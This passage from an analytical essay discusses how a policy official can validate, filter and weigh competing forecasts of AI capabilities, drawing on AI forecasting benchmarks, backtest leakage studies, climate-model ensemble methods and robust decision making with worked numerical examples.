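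Forecasters usually use a logarithmic scale for time horizons, so a forecast ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low. An official who scored AI forecasters on that scale would penalise large overshoots much less than some of these tests did.

Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This summer they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and AI seems to have solved one in September. Some experts treat the misses since 2022 as one large correlated error that may not recur. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method of starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting slightly works badly for AI.

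If the second group is right, ForecastBench may favour the wrong systems for the official's question, because it rewards a method that works on questions about conflicts and share prices. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to fix this. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the system just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

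The official should therefore ask for a full distribution of dates, because a single median could hide two problems. A forecaster that puts half its probability on 2027 would be harmful to follow if growth stalls, and one that gives 2027 almost no chance may be repeating the errors of the past few years.

### Explaining how without predicting when

An AI system might understand in detail how an attack could work and still predict poorly when one will happen. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, looked for a similar gap in science. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions about whether each would happen, by what mechanism and when. They then tested six language models, each on advances made after its training data ended.

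OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the correct mechanism from four options 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 49.1% of the time about whether an advance would occur, less than the 57% it would have scored by answering "no" to every question. The dates it predicted were on average nine and a half months too late. Meta's older Llama 3.3 scored worst of the six models on mechanisms but best on dates, though the models faced different sets of advances because their training data ended at different times.

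Part of the gap comes from the format, because recognising the right mechanism among four options is easier than thinking of it. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own approach, it scored 3.3 out of 10 for how well the proposal matched what scientists did.

The way the researchers built the questions may also make the models look worse at forecasting than they are. The researchers based one question on a finding from a published paper. It asked whether scientists would show by December 2025 that a particular type of drug could strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", reasoning that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning is sensible for most narrow findings anyone could describe, but not for one taken from a published paper.

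The dates have a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster expects a certain kind of result to arrive between 2025 and 2028, and is right about such results in general. The test includes only results published by March 2026, so the forecaster's central estimate will be too late for all of them. The study is good evidence that skill at explaining mechanisms doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting, but weaker evidence that AI systems expect science to move too slowly.

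### Testing on questions with known answers

Developers often backtest AI forecasters on questions that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues show that later information can reach the forecaster through the search engine, as well as through the leaks described in the first section. When they searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the top results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began. The search engine had ranked the old pages using later data. Some pages also carry the wrong date, or their owners have updated them since.

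A model's training data can also include material from after the cutoff date its developer states. GPT-4o normally behaved as if its knowledge ended in October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it the date was in November, it described a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on 15 November. They couldn't rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

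The choice of questions can also bias a test. Some benchmarks generate questions from old news stories, which mostly report things that happened. One benchmark included a question about whether somebody would find a body in a bin on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that benchmark's questions were too specific in this way, although they say this judgement is subjective. Simple classifiers that looked for shortcuts in the wording got over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

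A benchmark built from real questions can still be unbalanced. In an early version of ForecastBench, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. A system could rank highly on that version by learning how often conflicts escalate, so its rank would give the official little evidence of how well it forecasts AI capabilities.

FutureSearch argues that careful tests on past questions can work. Its benchmark has 1,907 resolved questions, each with a frozen collection of web pages from before the answer was known, and the company says that rankings on past questions track rankings on live ones. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an AI forecaster that it developed on the benchmark. The best outside support is that its bot finished first of 163 bots in a live Metaculus tournament in summer 2026. But one system's success can't show that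 the benchmark ranks other systems correctly. FutureSearch also warns that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses repeatedly.

Large sets of past questions help separate similar systems. On 1,810 such questions, FutureSearch's forecaster scored 0.010 better than the best single-model agent in its comparison, with an uncertainty of about ±0.003. If the score differences vary as much on live questions, the uncertainty would be about ±0.007 for a season of 300 questions. For 50 questions it would be about ±0.018, too large to detect a lead of 0.010.

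In a more independent check from finance, *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' scores on recent past questions with their scores on live ones, over matched one-week periods in the US market. With ordinary search, the average gap was 0.120. Blocking pages published after the forecast date reduced it to 0.062, and adding an AI filter to remove suspect content reduced it to 0.029. Leaks therefore probably caused much of the original gap.

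A gap of 0.029 may still matter for choosing a system, because most models that ranked next to each other with the same research software in the study's main comparison differed by less than that. The ranking won't change if the remaining error raises every score equally, but it may if some models benefit more from leaks. Results from one-week periods also can't show whether the ranking holds for forecasts several years ahead.

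### Forecasts that depend on a decision

The official needs to know how likely a serious attack is and how that probability changes if the safeguards are ready in 2028 instead of 2030. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Telling the Future argues that decision makers often can't do much with a single probability, because they need to know what would make the outcome more or less likely.

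AI companies already sell conditional forecasts, but there is little evidence of how good these forecasts are. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think current systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they expect gradual improvement. They are working on a new benchmark that should measure this skill better within a few months. Until then, a high rank on ForecastBench is weak evidence that a system is good at conditional forecasting.

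Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the official, because governments may build safeguards early when they already think the threat is high. Suppose the threat is equally likely to be high or low, and governments build safeguards early in 80% of high-threat cases and 20% of low-threat ones. The table gives invented chances of a serious attack.

| | High threat | Low threat | Correct conditional forecast | Average if threat levels are equally likely |
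|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards built early | 30% | 5% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Safeguards built late | 40% | 10% | 16% | 25% |

Early safeguards reduce the risk at both threat levels. But the conditional forecast is higher with early safeguards (25%) than with late ones (16%), because most governments that build early face a high threat. The official needs the last column, which compares the two choices at the same mix of threat levels. An AI forecaster could estimate it with little extra effort by making separate forecasts for each threat level and for many other circumstances. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this. No study has tested how well it works.

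Researchers at the Institute are using the game Freeciv to score forecasts of a decision's effects, because nobody can replay history with a different choice. In Freeciv, they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times. However, skill at predicting a game may not carry over to predicting governments and attackers.

The official can at least check whether an AI forecaster's answers satisfy the previous section's consistency formula for cruxes, which requires the overall forecast to equal the weighted average of the conditional ones. Some systems may fail, since earlier research that Paleka and colleagues cite found that language models are not very consistent. A system that fails has made at least one forecast the official shouldn't use, though forecasts that pass may still be inaccurate.

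## When a filter is justified: the cases compared

The table compares seven cases. In each, people scored models, methods or forecasters on one quantity, but the decision depended on another. The numbers of independent tests are rough, because results that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent results.

| What people selected | Validation target | Decision target | Metric | Independent tests | Did anyone test the transfer? |
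|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Past global warming | Local changes, such as rainfall | Fit to observed temperatures, or a permitted range of TCR | One historical record | Yes, on simulated futures |
| Curves that turn METR's task results into a time horizon | Results on held-out tasks | Success on long real tasks, such as an attack | Squared error, logarithmic score | At most 79 task families, few of them long | No |
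| Growth curves | Scores of AI models up to six months later | Year in which AI crosses a danger line | RMSE | About three six-month periods | No |
| Methods for forecasting benchmark scores | Question-answering benchmarks | Agent benchmarks | Average error | Three splits | Only afterwards, on three benchmarks |
| Bio Anchors and AI 2027 | Measured growth rates and indicators for 2025 | Date of transformative AI or superintelligence | Actual pace divided by forecast pace | A few, closely linked | No, apart from one early check on AI research |
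| Human forecasters | 38 resolved questions | Risks by 2100 | Standardised accuracy | Fewer than 38, and perhaps one on AI | Indirectly, by comparing accuracy with long-run beliefs |
| AI forecasters | Questions on prices, politics and conflict | AI capabilities and the effect of safeguards | Accuracy index | Many, but few on AI | Partly, on games and other growing series |

No case has both many tests and a close match between what was tested and what the official wants to predict. AI forecasters have answered many questions, but few about AI. Analysts test growth curves on the same measure the official wants to extrapolate, but over only about three separate periods.

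Climate scientists are the only group that tested the transfer without waiting for the outcome. Pimpale and colleagues had to wait a year to find out how their method did on agent benchmarks, and anyone who filters forecasts of risks in 2100 will have to wait much longer.

In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap between short-range accuracy and forecasts of AGI. They also see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters. Language models drafted most of the review's text under human direction.

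### The correlation a filter needs

Suppose each member of an ensemble has a validation loss $V$, which the official can measure, and a decision loss $D$, which nobody can measure yet. If the two are jointly normal across members with correlation $\rho$, a member with validation loss $v$ has an expected decision loss of

$$E[D\mid V=v]=\mu_D+\rho\,\sigma_D\,\frac{v-\mu_V}{\sigma_V}.$$

Now the official keeps the quarter of members with the lowest validation losses. In a normal distribution, the lowest quarter starts 0.674 standard deviations below the mean. The average within it is $0.318/0.25\approx1.27$ standard deviations below the mean, where 0.318 is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. The filter therefore lowers the mean decision loss by

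$$1.27\,\rho\,\sigma_D.$$

With $\rho=0.6$, the reduction is 0.76 standard deviations. If the members' dates are off by four years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years (invented figures), the survivors' dates are off by about 2.9 years on average. With $\rho=0$, the reduction is zero, the same as if the official had picked the survivors at random.

A filter is harmful when the trait it selects for is negatively correlated with accuracy. In the strategy games, language models' capability and long-range accuracy had a correlation of −0.42, so an official who kept only the most capable quarter of the models would have raised the mean loss by roughly half a standard deviation.

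The figure of 1.27 also holds only for a large ensemble. Keeping the best two of eight members gives 1.14, and keeping the best one of three, as the official might, gives 0.85.

Noise in the scores reduces the gain further. If only a share $R$ of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences between members, the correlation falls to $\rho\sqrt{R}$. This share grows with the number of independent tests $n$. If it is $r$ for a single test, then for the average of $n$ tests it is

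$$R=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The table uses $r=0.1$, which is an invented value, and gives the reduction in mean decision loss in standard deviations.

| Independent tests | Lasting share of variance | Reduction with ρ = 0.6 | Reduction with ρ = 0.2 | Reduction with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 12 | 57% | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 38 | 81% | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0 |

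Three tests on a closely related target reduce the loss more than an unlimited number of tests on a distant one. An official funding validation would therefore do better to pay for a few trials on defended test networks than for thousands more questions about share prices, provided the trials are closer to the decision target.

But nobody can calculate $\rho$ until the decision losses are known. Climate scientists sometimes use a substitute called an emergent constraint, which Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026) describe in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*. Researchers look for a strong relationship across the models between something measurable today and a projected future change, then use today's observations to narrow the projection. The review warns that this can produce overconfident predictions, because the relationship may come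 from a quirk of the models.

The risk is greater with AI growth curves because analysts decide which curves to include. An analyst could easily find that curves with faster growth today cross the danger line earlier, but adding a few that start fast and then flatten would weaken or even reverse that relationship.

### What a smaller ensemble loses

The formula above describes the average loss of individual members. The official may instead average their forecasts, which is usually more accurate because some errors cancel. Discarding members loses part of that benefit.

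If 20 forecasts have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the error of their average has a variance of $0.2+0.8/20=0.24$. If the official keeps five using a filter with no skill, the variance is $0.2+0.8/5=0.36$, which is 50% higher. To match the average of all 20, the five kept must have individual error variances about a third lower than the full group's. If those variances have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the 20 forecasts, that requires a $\rho$ of about 0.55 even with perfectly measured scores, so a filter with $\rho=0.6$ would barely improve on averaging them all.

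The break-even point is lower when forecasts share more of their errors. With a correlation of 0.6, the average of 20 forecasts has a variance of 0.62 and the average of five has 0.68, so the five kept need to be only 9% better. AI forecasts often rely on the same few data series, so the official may lose little of the benefit of averaging by dropping some. But the shared errors also leave fewer independent tests for deciding which to drop.

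A smaller ensemble also covers a narrower range. The highest and lowest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.3 for five draws. An official who kept five of 20 dates at random would therefore see the range shrink by 38% on average and might mistake this for greater certainty.

Katzenberger and colleagues report that in several climate studies, error fell substantially until the ensemble reached about five members, then fell much more slowly. They propose five as a starting minimum. In one of those studies, by Milinski and co-authors, subsets of two or three simulations showed warming after a volcanic eruption, although eruptions are known to cool the climate. The official already has fewer than five sources, with only three, but the proposed minimum comes from climate simulations and may not apply to AI forecasts.

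Filters can still improve an ensemble. The same review cites studies in which well-chosen subsets had an RMSE 10–20% lower than the full ensemble's for air temperature and about 12% lower for rainfall. But the choice must consider how similar the members are as well as how accurate they are. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) report in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that members chosen for performance alone can produce a worse average than members chosen at random. The most accurate members may be closely related models that make the same errors.

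For general use, they recommend "institutional democracy", which keeps one model from each institution, except that it removes copies submitted by different institutions and keeps clearly distinct models from the same one. This filter needs no scores. The official could likewise count two trend lines as one source if both came from METR's data, but keep a second forecast from the same organisation if it used a different method and different evidence.

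### Rejecting a forecast and ranking the rest

A low score can be a reason to reject a forecast if the official knows what caused the error and can trace that cause to the decision target. For example, the rate of algorithmic progress in Bio Anchors compounds in every later year of the model, so once analysts had measured the real rate, they could distrust the dates without a long series of scores. The hyperbola that reached an infinite time horizon in November 2025 also needed only one test, which was possible by that December.

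Ranking the remaining forecasts takes much more evidence. Two growth curves may both pass every check against past data, with one fitting slightly better. To prefer that one for a date in 2030, the official needs enough independent tests to show that the difference isn't luck, and a reason to expect it to matter then. The four curves in the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data had practically equal scores, so the official had good reason to keep them all, even though their forecast dates differed by years.

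Climate scientists have reached a similar position. Katzenberger and colleagues report that Mendlik and Gobiet propose removing only the severely unrealistic models, because a model's past performance is only weakly related to the change it projects. In one study of northern snow cover, researchers excluded models that put too much snow in areas where the snow was thin, an error in the same quantity they wanted to project.

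Rejecting a model because its projection is unusual is harder to defend. The third IPCC report, in 2001, discarded two models because they projected extreme warming. One early weighting method penalised any model far from the ensemble's average, even if it reproduced the current climate well. Agreement with the average is weak evidence of accuracy when the models share code. An official who dropped a 2027 forecast because the others cluster in the 2030s would be making the same mistake.

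Even a known error doesn't always justify rejecting a model, because another error may offset it, as in climate models with poor cloud formulas. A timeline model might likewise underestimate algorithmic progress and overestimate spending. Correcting only the underestimate of algorithmic progress would make its dates too early.

To guard against this, the official can ask the model's developers to correct the known error, check the other main inputs and run it again. If the corrected date no longer differs enough to affect the decision, there is little point in debating whether to exclude the original. If it differs a lot, the corrected version should usually replace the original, as it can for Bio Anchors. Rejecting the whole model makes sense when nobody can repair the fault.

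Scores can also mislead because forecasts influence what happens. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development. A warning about an attack may instead lead people to prevent it, which worsens the forecaster's score. If the official builds safeguards because a forecaster gave a 60% chance of a damaging attack, and the safeguards prevent it, the forecaster gets a poor Brier score of 0.36. That score would be a bad reason to exclude the forecaster next time.

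When several validation targets matter, each may favour different members. One forecast might do best on benchmark scores and another on companies' use of AI. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest making a separate selection for each target and keeping all the selections. If the selections give different answers, the official should count that disagreement as part of the uncertainty rather than hide it by adding the scores into one total.

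### Running an imperfect-model test on AI forecasts

The official can borrow the imperfect-model test from climate science, with each growth curve taking a turn as the truth.

Here is a small version with invented curves. All three have a time horizon of 12 hours today, doubling every four months. The official thinks the danger line is at 768 hours, which is six more doublings. If $y$ is the number of doublings from today and $t$ is the time in years, the curves are

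- steady: $y=3t$
- speeding up: $y=3t+0.5t^2$
- slowing: $y=3t-0.3t^2$ (a formula to use only until growth stops, after five years).

Two years ago, their horizons were about 11, 45 and 5 minutes. The official measures each curve's distance from the pretend truth as the RMSE of $y$ at half-yearly intervals over those two years, and keeps the closest curve. The comparison is with equal weights, the plain average of the available curves' dates. The last row adds a fourth truth, in which growth is steady until today and then drops to half its speed. All three original curves are available in that row.

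| Curve treated as the truth | Months until it crosses the line | Curve the filter keeps | Error of the kept curve | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 24 | Slowing | 9 months late | 2 months late |
| Speeding up | 19 | Steady | 5 months late | 10 months late |
| Slowing | 33 | Steady | 9 months early | 12 months early |
| Steady, then half speed | 48 | Steady | 24 months early | 23 months early |

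The filter is more accurate than equal weights when growth is speeding up or slowing, but less accurate when growth is steady, because the other two curves then err in opposite directions and their average is nearly right. Over the first three rows, both methods have an average error of just under eight months.

The fourth row is a harder test because its true curve has a break. The steady curve matches the past perfectly but crosses the line two years too early. The first three truths alone would not have revealed this failure, because each follows a single formula through past and future. An official who thinks a slowdown or a new training method is possible should include several such breaks at different dates.

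A realistic version would also include measurement noise. If each past estimate of the horizon has a standard error of one doubling, the noise makes the filter keep the other curve about a third of the time in the first row but rarely changes which curve it keeps in the next two.

The official should also score the test by the loss that matters for the decision. If only late safeguards do harm, the filter's errors in the first three rows total 14 months and those of equal weights total 12. If early safeguards also do harm, the filter could do better than equal weights.

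Results from one use of the test don't necessarily apply to another. Li and colleagues had success selecting models by past temperature trends but not by average temperatures. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which selecting models by their average temperatures from 1956 to 2013 improved the results for the rest of the century, but selecting them by temperature trends did not. The studies differ in region and method, so they don't show which measure is better in general. An official who wants to filter AI forecasts would have to run the test for the particular capability and year.

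Abramowitz and colleagues recommend choosing pretend truths that are about as far from the other members as real observations are. The official can check this by measuring the curves' past errors against both the pretend truths and METR's actual estimates, and seeing whether the two sets of errors are similar in size.

Abramowitz and colleagues discourage weighting or selecting models without some test on data not used in the fitting, since the risks may well outweigh the benefits. Passing such a test does not guarantee success, as the climate case showed. For AI forecasts, a first version of the test takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

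### Choosing without agreed probabilities

If no filter passes, and the panel and the trend analysts still disagree about the chance of early arrival, the official can use robust decision making. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, analysts run models many times to find out how a plan performs under different assumptions, instead of using them to describe a single best-estimate future.

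*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, by Lempert and co-authors, describes a method that starts from plans rather than forecasts. Analysts propose candidate plans, look for clusters of futures in which each plan does badly, and weigh the tradeoffs of protecting against those futures. They repeat these steps as they find better plans. A robust plan does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures.

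The official might first consider waiting until 2030 to build the safeguards. The analyst would test this plan against hundreds of combinations of growth rates, danger lines and construction times, and might find that waiting fails mainly when the horizon doubles in under five months and construction takes more than a year. The official could then ask whether construction could go faster, which may be easier to answer than which growth curve is right.

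A simpler calculation shows why people may not need to agree on probabilities. Suppose preparing now means a loss of 2, in any unit, and being unprepared for early arrival means a loss of 10. Preparing now prevents that loss entirely, and if the capability arrives late, there will be time to act without any extra loss.

| | Cost if arrival is early | Cost if arrival is late | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
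| Prepare now | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

If the chance of early arrival is $p$, waiting has an expected cost of $10p$. Preparing costs 2, so it has the lower expected cost whenever $p$ is above 20%. A panel that says 30% and an analyst who says 70% disagree widely, but both should prefer to prepare.

If they can't agree even on which side of 20% the chance lies, the official can use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the cost of a choice minus the cost of the best choice in the same future. The regret is 2 if the official prepares and arrival is late, and $10-2=8$ if the official waits and arrival is early, so under this rule the official prepares.

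### When discarding the fast forecast changes the decision

Suppose the official has five forecasts, one giving a 90% chance of early arrival and the other four giving 5% each. With equal weights the chance is 22%, so the official should prepare. If the official discards the 90% forecast, the chance falls to 5% and waiting has an expected loss of only 0.5, so the official should wait. Minimax regret also switches to waiting if the official then treats early arrival as impossible, because only the "late" column is left.

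Reducing the fast forecast's weight from 0.20 to 0.17, rather than excluding it, would also reverse the decision. If its weight is $w$, the chance of early arrival is $0.9w+0.05(1-w)$, which drops below 20% once $w$ is under about 0.18. But if the other four forecasts had each given 25%, discarding the fast one would not have changed the decision, and the official wouldn't need to settle whether it was any good.

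Waiting raises the official's expected loss from 2 to 9 if the fast forecast is right, while preparing raises it only from 0.5 to 2 if the slow forecasts are right. Someone who gives the two views even odds would therefore need evidence of about 4.7 to 1 against the fast forecast before waiting became the better choice. If their four results amount to one surprise, the experts' and superforecasters' records on AI differ by perhaps 3 to 1, which would not be enough here.

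The filter matters less when the official can change the plan later. Suppose the official spends 0.5 now on designs and monitoring, then pays another 2 to build the safeguards if the monitoring gives warning. If the monitoring catches 90% of early arrivals and gives no false alarms, the plan costs an average of $0.9\times2.5+0.1\times10.5=3.3$ when arrival is early and 0.5 when it is late. This staged plan has the lowest expected cost of the three when the chance of early arrival is between about 7% and 54%. At 22%, it costs 1.1, compared with 2 for preparing and 2.2 for waiting. At 5%, after the official has discarded the fast forecast, it costs 0.64, slightly more than waiting.

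Measured by average cost, the staged plan has a maximum regret of 1.3, compared with 2 for preparing immediately. But if the monitoring caught fewer than about 81% of early arrivals, preparing immediately would have the lower maximum regret.

Sarma and colleagues suggest fixing such triggers in advance, for example AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They warn that if AI development is very fast, there may be too little time to watch for evidence and then respond.

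### Does keeping every forecast reward bad ones?

One objection to keeping all the forecasts is that poor ones keep their influence. If no one is dropped for being wrong, forecasters have less reason to improve, and someone who wants attention can get it with an extreme prediction. Minimax regret makes this worse because it ignores how likely each future is.

Suppose someone adds a forecast of a catastrophic attack that would cost 100. Ordinary safeguards wouldn't stop it, but a much stronger defence costing 30 would stop both kinds of attack. The table gives the regret of each choice.

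| | Late arrival | Early arrival | Catastrophic attack | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 8 | 70 | 70 |
| Prepare now | 2 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Stronger defence | 30 | 28 | 0 | 30 |

The rule now favours the stronger defence, even if the chance of the catastrophic attack is one in a thousand. At that probability, the extra 28 would reduce the expected loss by only 0.1. The new forecast also makes waiting look slightly better than preparing, although it contains no information about ordinary attacks.

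Sarma and colleagues object similarly to policies that always plan for early AGI. The argument that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared can, if taken to extremes, justify almost any spending. They add that the costs of premature regulation are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the innovations it prevented. If preparing costs 4 instead of 2, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 20% to 40%, and if it costs more than 5, minimax regret favours waiting.

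One reply is that robust decision making doesn't have to follow the worst case. The official can calculate how likely the catastrophic attack must be to justify the stronger defence. That defence costs 28 more than ordinary safeguards and prevents a loss of 100, so the threshold is 28%. If even the most worried adviser puts the chance far below that, the official can set the stronger defence aside without settling on an exact figure.

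The official can also keep a forecast but give it less weight than the others. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* describes how to reduce the influence of hot models without rejecting any. Taking the median similarly limits the influence of extreme dates, but in the example with five forecasts it would put the chance of early arrival at 5% and remove the fast forecast's influence entirely. Before relying on the median, the official should check whether using it changes the decision.

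A member that looks bad on one measure may also be useful on another, as the hot climate models are. The equivalent in AI would be a forecaster who predicts dates that are too early but explains what slows attackers down better than anyone else does.

None of these replies justifies keeping a forecast with a known, uncorrected error that affects the decision. The official can require every forecast to state its assumptions, reject those that fail for a reason that matters to the decision, and publish the scores of the rest so that forecasters still have an incentive to be accurate. Someone has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include. A very strict standard of plausibility would be another filter, and the official should test whether it changes the decision, as with any other.
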